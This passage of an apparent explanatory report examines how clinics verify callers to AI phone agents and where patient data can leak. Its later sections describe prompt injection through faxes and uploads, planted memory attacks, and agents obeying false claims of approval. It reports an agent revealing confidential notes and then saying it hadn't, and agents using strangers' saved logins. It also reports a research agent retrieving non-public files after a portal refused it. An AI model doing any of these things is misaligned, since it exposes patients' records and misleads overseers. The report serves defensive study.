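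A callback still depends on the phone number in the chart. Someone who has taken over the patient's number or forwarded the patient's calls will get the call. If the chart lists the landline Ruth once shared with Daniel, he may answer. The check also locks out patients who are using a borrowed phone, can't take calls at work or ignore unknown numbers. Published error rates for callbacks are hard to find.

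When the agent returns a call, the patient can't be sure who is calling, since anyone can claim to be her clinic. Josephson (2026) reports in *Who is asking for the patient's data?* that Christopher Bramwell, Utah's chief privacy officer, argues that people should be able to verify the organization that asks them for proof of identity. Until they can, the agent could invite a doubtful patient to hang up and dial the clinic's published number. It should also not say that a cancer clinic is calling until it knows who has answered.

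### Portal login

A caller with a portal account can sign in during the call and read the agent a short number shown in the portal. Some clinics could also let patients start the call from the portal's app, so the login carries over. If the portal requires two factors, the login can meet level 2 authentication.

A message that only asks the patient to tap "approve" is weaker than one that gives them a number to read out. NIST no longer accepts approve-only messages, because attackers can send them repeatedly until an annoyed user agrees to one. Reading out a number at least shows that the person with access to the portal is taking part in the call.

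Portals can also offer passkeys, cryptographic keys stored on the patient's device that work only with the genuine site. A fake clinic can't trick a patient into reading one aloud. But callers have to use the app or website, and if they confirm their identity by reading a short number back to the agent, a fake clinic can trick them into revealing that number, just as it can with a texted code.

Many parents and other caregivers log in to portals with the patient's password, so a successful login doesn't prove that the user is the patient. An impostor can also get in through a weak password reset, or open an account in the patient's name if the clinic verifies identity only by asking questions.

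Patients can't use the portal login if they have no account or internet access, or have forgotten their password. Many people phone a clinic because they can't get into the portal, so the agent needs another way to verify their identity.

### An identity document with a live face image

In a photo ID check, the patient photographs a driver's license or passport and then takes a selfie. Software checks that the document looks genuine, that a live person took the selfie and that the faces match. On a call, the agent has to text a link to the caller, who needs a smartphone. This is a lot to ask of someone rescheduling an appointment, so the check makes more sense as a one-time step for opening a portal account.

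The US General Services Administration tested how often commercial remote identity verification products reject honest people. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) analyzed results from 3,991 people who tried five products on their own mobile devices. The products wrongly rejected 10.5%, 14.3%, 14.6%, 15.8% and 53.1% of them.

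The product with the 15.8% average rejected more than 21.3% of Black participants and more than 21.3% of those with the darkest skin tones. Fatima and colleagues would attribute a rate of up to 21.3% to chance. Another product rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants at an unusually low rate. The other three showed no statistically clear differences between groups, although one of them rejected more than half of all participants.

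Real patients might do better or worse than these volunteers. Fatima and colleagues counted only people who completed all five checks, and those who gave up may have been less comfortable with the technology. But the volunteers never learned whether they had passed, so they couldn't retake a blurry photo as a patient could. The results also leave out fraud, so they don't show which product best stops impostors.

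Under NIST's limits, face comparison software may wrongly match at most 1 in 10,000 impostors and wrongly reject at most 1 in 100 genuine people, and no group may fare more than 25% worse than the population as a whole. The limits for document checks are much looser, allowing 10% of fake documents to be accepted and 10% of genuine ones to be rejected. If the two checks wrongly reject people independently of each other, a product that just meets both limits would reject 1 − (0.90 × 0.99), or 10.9%, of honest applicants. Nearly all of those rejections would come from the document check, and the total is close to the best result in the government test.

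Attackers can also skip the camera and feed forged images or video directly into the software. According to NIST, every kind of remote proofing is vulnerable to this in some way, including a live video session with a trained employee. NIST requires organizations to analyze the images for tampering and for signs that a real camera produced them. On video calls, employees must also make unpredictable requests, such as asking the person to pass an object in front of their face. NIST acknowledges that liveness and document-capture checks cannot stop every such attack.

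Patients without an identity document or a smartphone can't use this check. NIST recommends offering them a trusted referee, someone trained and authorized to judge unusual cases. It also recommends letting someone who knows the applicant vouch for them, once that person has gone through identity proofing at the same level or higher. Naomi could vouch for Ruth this way.

A code sent by mail is another way to finish level 2 proofing. NIST lets codes mailed within the contiguous United States stay valid for 21 days, but clinics will soon have only 15 days to answer a records request. A clinic that falls back on mail therefore has to send the letter almost immediately. NIST also warns that relatives can intercept these letters.

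### Voice recognition

Voice recognition software turns a sample of the patient's speech into numbers and scores how closely a later caller's voice matches the sample. It suits phone calls because the caller only has to talk. But a stroke, throat surgery or a bad cold can change someone's voice, and some patients don't speak.

NIST bars voice comparison in authentication. It permits face and fingerprint comparison only if they are used with a physical device and users have a non-biometric alternative.

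Voice cloning is a worry because listeners often mistake clones for real voices. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people from their answers to two prompts. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. They accepted a clone as the real person about 80% of the time. In another, 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices.

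In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners, who compared recordings of 100 public figures with clones and with other people's voices. Listeners heard a clone as the same person in 59% of responses, compared with 69% for two genuine recordings of one person and 26% for recordings of two different people. A clone was therefore accepted almost as often as the real speaker recorded on another day.

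A clerk who takes over a call may think she recognizes the patient's voice, and telling her to listen for fakes may not help much. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) reports that 1,768 listeners caught 71.2% of fake clips, almost the same share as in a 2021 study, but only 61.3% of those made with commercial tools. Accuracy on real voices was 64.1%, down from 72.7% in the 2021 study. If clinic staff were equally accurate, they would suspect about one genuine patient in three. Short training doesn't seem to fix this. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 30 Mandarin speakers about 12 minutes of labeled examples and found only minimal improvement.

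Software can detect audio deepfakes much better than people can, but its accuracy depends heavily on the recording. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, a detector was right 94.5% of the time. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a vendor's report on its own products, gives an accuracy of 99.93%, or three errors in 4,524 files.

Detectors did far worse in other tests. Researchers often report an equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set to miss fakes at the same rate as it flags real voices. Guessing gives 50%. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), from the same vendor, cites a test in which detectors had equal error rates between 38% and 56% on speech that researchers had played through loudspeakers and recorded again, much as an impostor would do by holding a phone up to a speaker. On fakes collected from social media, the rates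 were between 40% and 50%.

Phone lines make fake voices harder to detect because they remove high frequencies that can reveal a fake. The detector in *SENTRY* (2026) was 98.75% accurate on full-range audio and 94.75% on phone-quality audio, though the two sets of recordings also differed in other ways. Most detectors are also designed to analyze a complete recording, according to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026), but a phone agent needs a result during the call.

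Even a perfect detector of synthetic voices wouldn't establish who is calling. A patient who can't speak may use a device with a synthetic voice, and a patient's own AI agent will normally have one too. An impostor can use her own voice if the clinic has no earlier recording to compare it with.

### What error rates mean over 10,000 calls

Suppose a clinic's agent gets 10,000 requests for patient information a month, 10 from impostors and 9,990 from patients entitled to an answer. Suppose also that asking for birth date and ZIP code lets through 50% of impostors and rejects 4% of patients, while texting a code lets through 10% of impostors and rejects 10% of patients. These rates are invented because there are no good public measurements for phone agents.

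With one attempt per caller, the questions let in 5 impostors and turn away about 400 patients, while the code lets in 1 impostor and turns away 999 patients. Switching to the code therefore stops 4 more impostors but turns away about 600 more patients, or about 150 for each additional impostor stopped. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on what the impostors would have learned and how easily the patients can prove their identity another way.

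Nearly everyone who fails either check is a real patient. The questions reject about 405 callers, of whom 5 are impostors, and the code rejects 1,008, of whom 9 are impostors. A clinic that treated every failure of either check as attempted fraud would be wrong about 99% of the time.

A cloned-voice detector has the same problem. At the 5.05% equal error rate that *SENTRY* reports for phone-quality audio, it would flag about 505 genuine patients while catching nine or ten impostors, even if every impostor used a clone. At the 0.1% false alarm rate in the vendor's report, it would flag only about 10 genuine patients. A clinic would need to test a detector on its own calls to find out which rate is closer to its own.

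If the agent lets callers try again and each attempt is independent, an impostor who has probability *p* of passing a single attempt has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of passing at least once in *n* attempts. For the code, where *p* is 0.1, ten attempts give 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

| Attempts allowed | Impostors admitted by questions | Patients rejected by questions | Impostors admitted by code | Patients rejected by code |
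|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 400 | 1 | 999 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

With unlimited retries, every impostor eventually gets past either check. The columns for patients are too optimistic because real failures aren't independent. Ruth's new ZIP code will fail on every attempt until someone corrects her chart, while an impostor who guesses wrong can try a different answer. Extra attempts weaken texted codes less, since someone without access to Ruth's phone gains little by requesting another text.

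NIST allows at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on an account. An impostor with 100 guesses has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a random six-digit code, but a 27% chance of guessing a birthday if they already know the year, because there are only 365 dates to try. A clinic that asks for personal facts therefore needs a much lower limit. It also has to track failed attempts on the patient's record across calls, or an impostor can reset the count by calling again.

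A low limit on attempts could also let someone lock Ruth out by failing on purpose. After the last permitted attempt, the agent should offer another check or a transfer to a person instead of blocking access to her record.

The agent also shouldn't reveal which answer was wrong. If an impostor knows Ruth's birth year but has to guess both her birthday and the last four digits of her Social Security number, there are 3.65 million possible combinations. If the agent says which answer was wrong, the impostor can guess each one separately and needs at most 10,365 guesses. For identity proofing, NIST requires organizations to prevent applicants from using this kind of feedback to learn whether their details are accurate.

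### Reusing one proofing across organizations

Patients often have to prove who they are again at each new clinic. Health Data Management reports that Kristen Valdes of b.well described managing more than 40 portals for her daughter, who has a rare disease, and called for "one universal modern identity". With such an identity, one service would verify who a patient is and then confirm it whenever the patient logs in to a participating organization. NIST already accepts a successful login to certain existing accounts as part of level 2 identity proofing.

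Reusable identity proofing could spare patients many false rejects. If a document check wrongly rejects 10.5% of people each time and the failures are independent, a patient who goes through it at five clinics has a 43% chance of failing at least once. If all five clinics accepted a single proofing, the chance would stay at 10.5%. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, since someone with a worn license or an old phone may fail at every clinic.

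When several clinics accept the same login, an impostor who passes the identity check once, or who later steals the login, could reach the patient's records at all of them. The login service therefore needs a quick way to cancel a login and notify those clinics. Each clinic would still have to check for itself that the login is matched to the right patient record and that the person has authority to access it.

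The payer-to-payer demonstration that Josephson described in November 2026 reused proof about health plans and their representatives, not about patients. When a member changes insurers, the new plan may need records from the old one. Mark Scrimshire, chief technology officer of Onyx Technology, described spending months connecting to hundreds of insurers, because someone had to find the right contact and arrange reviews before any data could move. At a conference held by DirectTrust, an organization that works on secure health data exchange, presenters showed how a plan's representative could use a digital credential to establish her role. The software registered and requested data only after the receiving organization had reviewed the credential and approved the connection.

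Josephson is chief strategy officer of healthKERI, which took part in the demonstration, so he has a stake in the approach. He nonetheless proposes a harder test, in which a second partner would have to accept the same credential and explain what it relied on. DirectTrust and its partners are still working out who would oversee the organizations that issue these credentials.

In the Health Gorilla dispute, a credential like this might have blocked the requests that someone allegedly made under SelfRx's directory entry. It would have been less effective against GuardDog Telehealth, which requested records under its own name for patients it wasn't treating.

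## Where do AI agents create new ways for health information to leak?

An AI agent can disclose health information to the wrong person even when the clinic has chosen a sound identity check. The table lists nine ways this can happen. Human clerks fail in most of these ways too, but an agent can repeat one mistake across thousands of calls before anyone notices. No public report appears to describe a US clinic's phone agent reading records to an impostor. Most of the evidence comes from experiments, many of them set in banks, shops or utilities.

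| Route | Does a human clerk fail this way? | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming or correcting guesses | Yes | Experiments outside health care |
| Accepting a claimed relationship | Yes | Incidents with human clerks, experiments with agents |
| Opening the wrong record | Yes | Experiments on mishearing, reasoning for the rest |
| Obeying hidden text | Rarely | Experiments outside health care |
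| Using a credential that can read every chart | Yes, by snooping | Experiment with invented health records |
| Carrying details between callers | Occasionally | Experiment outside health care |
| Speaking to whoever answers the phone | Yes | Reasoning, and an incident with a human caller |
| Leaving copies elsewhere | Yes, usually fewer | Incidents |
| Facing thousands of attempts at once | Hardly, since staff answer one call at a time | Reasoning |

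### Confirming or correcting a caller's guesses

A caller gives Ruth Adler's name and guesses her birth date. The agent compares the guess with her chart and replies that the name is right but the date is wrong. It may also offer the correct date and ask if that's what the caller meant. The caller then calls back and passes the identity check.

A voice agent can't reveal the correct identity details if it never sees them. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) ran 4,200 simulated calls to an electric utility's billing line, with an AI model playing each caller. The 14 voice agents sent the caller's details to a checking tool, which reported only whether the details matched and how many attempts remained. Code blocked access to every account until they matched. The agents therefore had no real account number to give away, though they could still have invented one. On 99.0%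 of the calls with a verdict, the agent disclosed nothing and used no account tool before verification.

Agents that could see the answers did much worse. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 voice agents at a fictional bank in 3,300 calls. These agents could look up a customer's record to check the caller's answers, but they were not allowed to read any of it back until the answers matched. They passed only 13 of 33 calls in which the caller tried to find out which detail was wrong, 11 of 33 in which the caller tried to get a name or address, and 11 of 33 with repeated failed attempts.

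The bank may have had fewer leaks than those failures suggest, because an agent could also fail a call for another reason. The two tests also didn't compare the designs under the same conditions, since these bank callers were trying to extract information, while the utility's callers mostly wanted help with a bill.

An agent can leak information while verifying a caller, even if it refuses to skip a check. In a sample call from *IHBench* (2026), which tests how voice agents recover from interruptions, the caller gives a case number and the agent replies, "Thanks, that matches our records." When the caller then objects to giving a birth date, the agent politely insists, but it has already confirmed that the case number is real. At a cancer clinic, that confirmation could tell an impostor that the number belongs to a patient.

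Human contact center workers make the same mistake often enough for employers to check for it. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) describes a quality check that marks a worker down for a "HIPAA violation" if the worker states a customer's birth date, address or insurance number before the customer does. Workers may confirm these details once the caller has provided them, so a caller who guesses correctly can still have the guess confirmed.

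### Accepting a claimed relationship

A caller says, "I'm his daughter, I handle his appointments," and gives the father's name and birth date. The agent finds a matching chart and treats the match as support for everything the caller said, although the match doesn't show who the caller is or that the father has a daughter.

A clinic's own instructions can cause an agent to leak health information. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents handle emotional users, includes a policy for a telehealth agent. The agent must locate the patient by email, or by name and birth date. It may help only one patient per conversation and must refuse requests about anyone else, "unless for aged parents or kids." The exception requires no proof. An agent that followed the policy would discuss Edith Dunn's appointments with her daughter Carol, who has no proxy paperwork, and with anyone else who claimed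 to be Edith's child. The policy was written for a test, but a busy clinic could easily write a similar one.

Tests like this belong to the tau-bench family, in which an AI model plays a customer and the agent must follow a written company policy. They measure whether the agent obeys the policy, but not whether the policy stops impostors. For example, the rule in *τ-Knowledge* (2026) accepts any two of date of birth, email, phone number and address. Daniel Adler knows at least two of those for Ruth, so his friend would pass as Ruth even if the agent had a perfect score on the test.

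Some models also accept a user's unverified claim of authority. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) ran 374,000 trials with five language models and 100 invented patient records. Some tasks required only clinical facts, but the agent also had a tool that returned patients' identifying details. They worded the same request in seven ways, one falsely claiming that someone had approved the workflow.

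When instructions restricted access, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus used the identity tool in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials if the user simply asked the question, but in 43% to 76% if the user claimed approval. Claude Opus 4.8 never used it unnecessarily, and GPT-5.5 stopped doing so entirely under the two strictest sets of instructions. Lee and colleagues tested those two models with fewer wordings and different settings, so the ranking is tentative.

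Voice agents resisted false authority better in the bank test. Meyer and colleagues report that agents passed all 33 calls from a supposed branch manager and 32 of 33 in which the caller applied pressure as a bank employee. They passed slightly fewer, 29 of 33, when callers claimed to have been verified already. A false claim to be family may be harder to refuse, because a clinic wants its agent to help relatives.

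Small models may disclose protected information even when no one tries to deceive them. *MemArena* (2026), a test of personal memory assistants, included 73 questions that the assistant should have refused to answer. Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B disclosed 94% to 99% of the protected facts when the questions came without false claims. Adding false claims to be the information's owner, or to have the owner's permission, therefore made little difference. A clinic that runs a small model to save money shouldn't rely on the model to withhold protected information.

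People also believe false claims of a relationship, as the nurses at the London hospital and the call center staff at 1&1 did. A clerk may notice a caller's hesitation that an AI agent misses, but the agent can check a list of approved relatives on every call.

### Opening the wrong patient's record

An agent can mishear a name or a digit, find a patient with similar details, and open that patient's chart. An honest caller then hears about someone else's visit.

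Mishearing is common even in short, cooperative calls. In *τ-Elicitation*, Ray and Barres (2026) gave voice agents 200 simulated callbacks, most of them to collect a single missing detail. Although the callers spelled accurately and corrected mistakes when asked, three of the systems got the detail wrong on the first try in 42%, 65% and 69% of cases. The same tasks caused no failures in text, so the problem lay in listening and in repairing errors.

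Each task ran under ordinary, noisy and interrupted conditions. Agents got the detail exactly right under all three conditions for 60% of dates, 47% of phone numbers, 30% of people's names and 2% of medications. Reading a detail back or asking for the spelling didn't reliably help, because agents corrected only 24% to 37% of the errors they checked this way. In a smaller set of calls that collected three details, agents got all three right 53% of the time. A fixed procedure of spelling, reading back and confirming raised success considerably but added 21 to 28 seconds per call. Ray works for Sierra, which sells customer service agents.

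Most misheard details will match no patient, so the usual result is a false reject. In *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), authentication was the most common obstacle because agents failed to transcribe names and emails, even when callers spelled them. The 278 tasks covered shops, airlines and phone companies. Voice agents completed 31% to 51% of the tasks with clear audio and 26% to 38% with realistic noise and accents, compared with 85% for a text model. On the shopping tasks, accents alone lowered completion by 10 percentage points on average and by 18 for one provider. The models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and the accents were synthetic.

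Misheard details cause a leak only if they match another patient. A match is more likely with twins, with a father and son who share a name, or with a search that accepts approximate spellings. There is no published rate for leaks of this kind by phone agents.

Other voices in the room add another risk. In the utility test, Meyer and colleagues found that a television in the background reduced the share of calls completed from 38.7% to 8.6%. Some agents mistook the broadcast for the caller's speech and answered it. An agent could mistake a nearby relative's "yes" for the patient's consent in the same way.

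Clerks also mishear names and pick the wrong patient from a list of people with the same name. None of these tests measured how often clerks make these mistakes on the same calls.

### Obeying text hidden in a form, upload or fax

In prompt injection, someone places instructions for an AI agent in a document, perhaps in text that a human reader wouldn't see. The clinic's software converts the document to text, and the agent reads it to file or summarize it. The agent then treats the planted text as an instruction and may look up or send information that the task didn't require.

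*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) describes attacks in which content planted by an attacker stays in an agent's session, memory or reusable skills and takes effect during a later, unrelated request. Leading agents remained vulnerable to these delayed attacks even when they resisted most attacks within a single interaction. At a clinic, a fax received on Monday could change what the agent does on another patient's call on Thursday. Staff who reviewed only Thursday's call would find nothing suspicious in what the caller said.

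Agents seem to resist instructions more easily when the caller speaks them. In the bank test, Meyer and colleagues found that agents passed 32 of 33 such calls, and the other call produced no verdict. That result doesn't cover instructions in documents, which an agent may read without a caller on the line.

No clinic's intake agent in the US is known to have obeyed a hidden instruction, but security experts told Bettelheim that an outsider could inject prompts that make a physician's bot look up sensitive information. A clerk who saw such an instruction would normally ignore it or show it to a colleague. People are more vulnerable to a forged letter that looks official than to a hidden instruction.

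### Working under a credential that can read every chart

Suppose an agent works through one background account, as Amazon's does. It needs only Ruth's next appointment, but it also retrieves her address and diagnosis, or it sends the wrong patient number. In either case, the record system supplies the data because the account has permission.

Lee and colleagues show why listening to calls isn't enough to detect unnecessary identity lookups. Under the strictest instructions, the three weaker models still made such lookups in 1.3% to 6.7% of trials. In roughly half to nine-tenths of those lookups, the agent's answer contained no identifying details. The lookups also did not clearly improve the answers. The models' written reasoning often cited the user's instructions or a plan to gather all the information first.

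HIPAA generally requires a covered entity to limit its use of PHI to the minimum necessary, with an exception for treatment. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that judging each lookup separately is stricter than the law. Strictness can also lead agents to skip necessary lookups. Under one set of restrictions, Claude Opus 4.8 omitted 15.4% of the identity lookups that its tasks required.

An agent may disclose information it has retrieved. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes, in which three unnamed models carried out 12 ordinary office and customer service tasks with no attacker involved. Agents completed between 15% and 58% of runs with no errors in either the task or the handling of data, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute's setup.

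In one run, a refund agent verified a customer by email and billing address, then read internal notes marking the customer as a risk. It wrote in its reasoning that it must not reveal the notes, but it revealed them and then reported that it hadn't. A clinic's chart might contain a note such as "do not speak to husband". If the agent repeated that note to Daniel, he would learn what Ruth had told the clinic, even if he never heard her appointment time.

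Results in the Singapore setup were worse when a customer demanded a supplier's name and prices. Two of the models did the assigned task correctly every time but broke at least one data rule in every run, while the third broke none. The differences between models matter more than the average because a clinic buys one product. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), an earlier set of business tasks, pioneered explicit tests of whether agents recognize confidential information. In those tests, the models of that time rarely did so unless instructed.

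Some agents work under a clinician's identity instead of a separate service account. In the Imprivata survey of health care officials, 35% of respondents' organizations ran agents under a clinician's delegated identity, 46% used a mixture and 16% used only separate service accounts, according to *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026). If the record system doesn't distinguish the agent from the doctor, a log entry in the doctor's name won't show which of them opened the chart.

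Brinsa notes that Imprivata's report ends with a product pitch and that its method page doesn't describe how the survey recruited people or how many declined. In the survey, 72% of respondents reported AI tools without formal IT approval "at least occasionally", which doesn't mean that 72% of tools lack approval. The survey didn't link any of these tools to a leak. In the same survey, 86% said they were fairly confident they could fully control what their agents do.

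An agent may also look for a way around a refusal. Brinsa reports that in June 2026, a government statistics portal repeatedly refused requests from an OpenAI research agent studying health spending in Australia, and the agent found another way to retrieve non-public files. Officials said no personal data appeared to have been taken, but a forensic review was still under way when the prime minister disclosed the incident. The incident shows that refusing an agent's requests is not the same as blocking its access to the data, although it involved neither a clinic nor a phone agent.

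Hospital employees have long misused broad access to records to look up neighbors, celebrities and former partners. They usually know this is wrong, and the hospital can question or dismiss them. An AI agent that opens records it doesn't need has no personal motive, so the usual warning signs of snooping, such as an employee and patient sharing a surname, may not appear.

### Carrying details from one caller to the next

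An agent with long-term memory writes notes during a call to save time later. If the clinic keeps all these notes in one store, the agent can retrieve another patient's details when it searches for information for the next caller. For example, if a note reads "send codes to the new cell number" without specifying whose number it is, the agent could send one patient's code to another patient's phone.

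*Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) tested AI agents with 763 logins belonging to 99 simulated users of shopping, email and payment apps. In the main setup, the memory search returned another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that a task needed. Agents rarely used those logins. DeepSeek Flash did so in at most 3 of 60 runs with ordinary notes, and Claude Sonnet 5 in none of 30.

In a harder case, the researchers then removed the user's own login for one app and presented another person's login as the user's. All seven models, including two from the GPT-6 family, used the wrong login in 80% to 94% of runs, and they changed the other person's account in up to 43% of runs. In one run, an agent bought the requested earbuds with a stranger's saved card, and the test's official check marked the task as a success.

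Across 305 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the notes named an owner, naming the owner in each note reduced misuse from 92 runs to 1. But when a note named the wrong owner, most of the misuse returned. In a clinic, a mistaken record match on one call could therefore cause another mistake on the next.

This experiment involved logins rather than medical facts, and the paper doesn't present the harder case as typical, but the same route could expose other kinds of information. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes other experiments with invented users in which a pooled search returned someone else's entries. Keeping separate stores or checking who owned the entries prevented this.

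A clerk can mix up two patients when the previous chart is still open on screen, but few clerks could remember hundreds of earlier callers' details and apply them to the wrong person.

### Speaking to whoever answers an outbound call

An AI agent can leak health information if it doesn't verify who has answered the phone. For example, an agent calls the number on file, an old landline, and tells the person who answers that it's calling to confirm Ruth Adler's Thursday appointment at the cancer clinic. If that person is Daniel, the agent has disclosed Ruth's health information to him. Leaving the message on a shared answering machine can also disclose it to other people who use the machine.

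None of the voice tests measured what an agent tells the wrong person on an outbound call, so the case against agents here is based on reasoning. Human callers do make this mistake. In one case that HHS resolved, a hospital employee called a patient's home number, although she had asked the hospital to use her work number, and left a message with her daughter that described the patient's condition and treatment plan.

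An agent makes the same mistakes as a clerk, but faster. Suppose a clinic's agent places 5,000 reminder calls in one morning and 2% of the numbers are out of date (an invented rate). It would call 100 wrong numbers that morning. A clerk would take several weeks to work through the same list and might stop after the first few complaints.

Software may also misjudge who is speaking. Ray and colleagues found that OpenAI's early 2026 voice system almost always responded to speech and sounds it should have ignored, such as coughs and remarks to someone else in the room. When an AI agent calls a patient, a child who says "yes, she's here" could receive the message meant for the mother.

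### Leaving copies in transcripts and vendors' systems

The best-documented incident involving an AI agent and patient information happened at a hospital in Ontario. It involved a note-taking tool, not a phone agent, and Canadian law applied. The provincial privacy regulator, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, describes the incident in a letter, *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025).

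Scassa explains in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that a transcription tool such as Otter.ai can join, transcribe and share a meeting without any direct action by its user. In one case, a physician had used his personal email address, against hospital policy, for a recurring online meeting of liver specialists. He left the hospital in June 2023, but the organizer never removed him from the invitation. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai on his own device. The tool found the invitation in his personal calendar, joined the meeting on September 23 and recorded it without notice.

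The doctors discussed seven patients, and the transcript included names, diagnoses and treatment. The tool then emailed people on the invitation a summary and access to the transcript. The hospital found out from that email. Of the 65 people it was sent to, 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital.

The vendor's copy was harder to deal with. The hospital told the former physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he didn't respond. More than a year after the meeting, the regulator concluded that the hospital should have asked the company itself and recommended that it do so. It also recommended that hosts admit each participant from a virtual lobby. The hospital notified five of the patients by letter in December 2024; the other two had died.

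The leak happened without anyone deceiving the tool or breaking into a system. A human guest could have stayed on the invitation list just as long, but would have had to decide to attend, take notes and send them to 65 people. A US hospital in the same position might have had less control over this copy than over one held by its own supplier, because the tool was working for the physician. Its maker probably wouldn't have been the hospital's business associate, and no HIPAA contract would have required it to delete the copy.

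Each new vendor also gives a clinic another database that could be exposed, even with a contract in place. Serviceaide, which sells AI agents for support desks, reported in 2025 that a database belonging to its customer Catholic Health, a hospital system in Buffalo, New York, had been open to the internet for almost seven weeks in late 2024. The database held information on about 483,000 patients, including medical details for some. Serviceaide found no evidence that anyone had copied the data but couldn't rule it out. The database had been left unprotected, a mistake any software company can make, and nothing suggests that an agent disclosed the records.

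Agents can create further copies of health information when they use outside tools. In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), agents copied protected details from a profile into a tool request in 60 of 120 sessions. In those 60 sessions, they included an average of 3.25 of the profile's four protected fields. Every configuration leaked at least once. A clinic's agent booking a patient's ride could likewise send the diagnosis along with the address.

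Agents can also leak information from stored messages. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that had access to its owner's email and disclosed sensitive details to someone else while explaining what a message was about. Nobody had marked those details as secret, and patients seldom mark such details in their emails to a clinic either.

An AI agent's copies are both more useful and more dangerous than a clerk's records because they can include a full transcript of every conversation. Clerks also leak information, by leaving notes on desks or forwarding emails to the wrong address, but they don't usually produce such complete records.

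### Facing thousands of attempts at once

Unlike a receptionist, an AI agent can answer many calls at once, so an impostor who also uses software could make thousands of calls without creating a queue that staff would notice. This risk is an inference, as no public report describes such an attack on a clinic.

A limit on attempts per patient helps less against an impostor who doesn't care whose record opens. Suppose an impostor has a list of 10,000 patients and knows everything the agent asks for except the day and month of birth. Three guesses per patient give a 3 in 365 chance, or about 0.8%, of opening any one chart. Across the whole list, the impostor would open about 82 charts, although no patient's record would show more than three wrong answers. At three minutes each, 10,000 calls would take human staff 500 hours. The leading voice agents in Meyer and colleagues' utility test cost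 about 20 cents per call before telephone charges, so an AI caller with the same cost per call could make all 10,000 for roughly $2,000 plus those charges.

Impostors can also exploit an AI agent's inconsistency by calling back, as a patient might after a bad answer, because they need only one call to succeed. *EVA-Bench* (2026) tested 12 voice systems several times on each of 213 workplace scenarios. For the median system, the share of scenarios in which it met the accuracy standard at least once was 44 percentage points higher than the share in which it met the standard every time.

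Small failure rates add up over repeated calls. If an agent broke its verification rule on 1% of calls, independently of one another, an impostor who called 100 times would have a 63% chance of encountering at least one failure. However, the utility test measured its 1% rate with callers who weren't trying to get around the rule.

### What an agent does better than a clerk

A clerk at the end of a long shift may skip a question, mistake the caller's voice for the patient's, or give in because the caller is crying. Code that locks the record until verification succeeds works the same way all day. That lock is the strongest argument for agents, and Meyer and colleagues' 99.0% figure supports it. The bank agents' refusals of a supposed branch manager are also encouraging, since callers posing as colleagues have repeatedly fooled human help desks.

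Agents are also much easier to test than receptionists. The bank and utility tests involved 7,500 calls in total, and a clinic could never put its receptionists through that many staged deceptions. With an agent, the clinic can repeat the same calls after every change to the model or instructions. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (2026) describes this kind of testing for an appointment-scheduling agent, CareConnect, which completed 91.8% of tasks and complied with safety requirements 96.0% of the time across 680 invented scenarios. The researchers haven't yet tried it with real patients, and an overall safety score doesn't show how it would treat an impostor.

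The code around the model applies the agent's script every time, but the model itself is less consistent. When Meyer and colleagues repeated the 100 tasks in the utility test, the median system had both passes and failures on 45 of them, though the background noise also changed between attempts. Consistency can also be a disadvantage. If the script makes an exception for "aged parents or kids", the agent will offer it to every caller, while at least some clerks would ask a question first.

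Bulk tests also have weaknesses. Baek and colleagues gave the same scenarios and models to two institutes, which built their test systems separately and got different scores. Simulated callers can also misjudge whether a call succeeded. In the utility test, 54% of the calls that the caller considered successful had failed, usually because the caller could hear the agent's assurance but couldn't see what the agent had done. A clinic that measures its agent by patient satisfaction would miss the same errors.

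None of these studies tested receptionists and agents with the same impostors, so we don't yet know which leaks more per call. An agent that leaks half as often as a receptionist would still disclose more in total if it took more than twice as many calls.

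## How can a clinic tell that a patient's own AI agent is authorized?

A clinic can check fairly well whether a patient's agent is authorized if the agent connects to the record system with a digital permission that the patient granted by signing in. The clinic can tell much less if the agent logs in with the patient's password, and almost nothing if the agent phones. No settled standard yet exists for one voice agent to prove to another that a patient sent it.

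### What patients' agents can do in late 2026

OpenAI opened Health in ChatGPT to US users in July 2026. The feature lets ChatGPT read a user's medical records when it answers questions. More than 300 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). To connect their records, users search for their provider, sign in with that provider and consent to the connection, according to OpenAI's current help page, *Health in ChatGPT*. They can disconnect at any time. OpenAI then deletes the synced records within 30 days, but anything that has already come up in a chat stays until the user deletes the chat.

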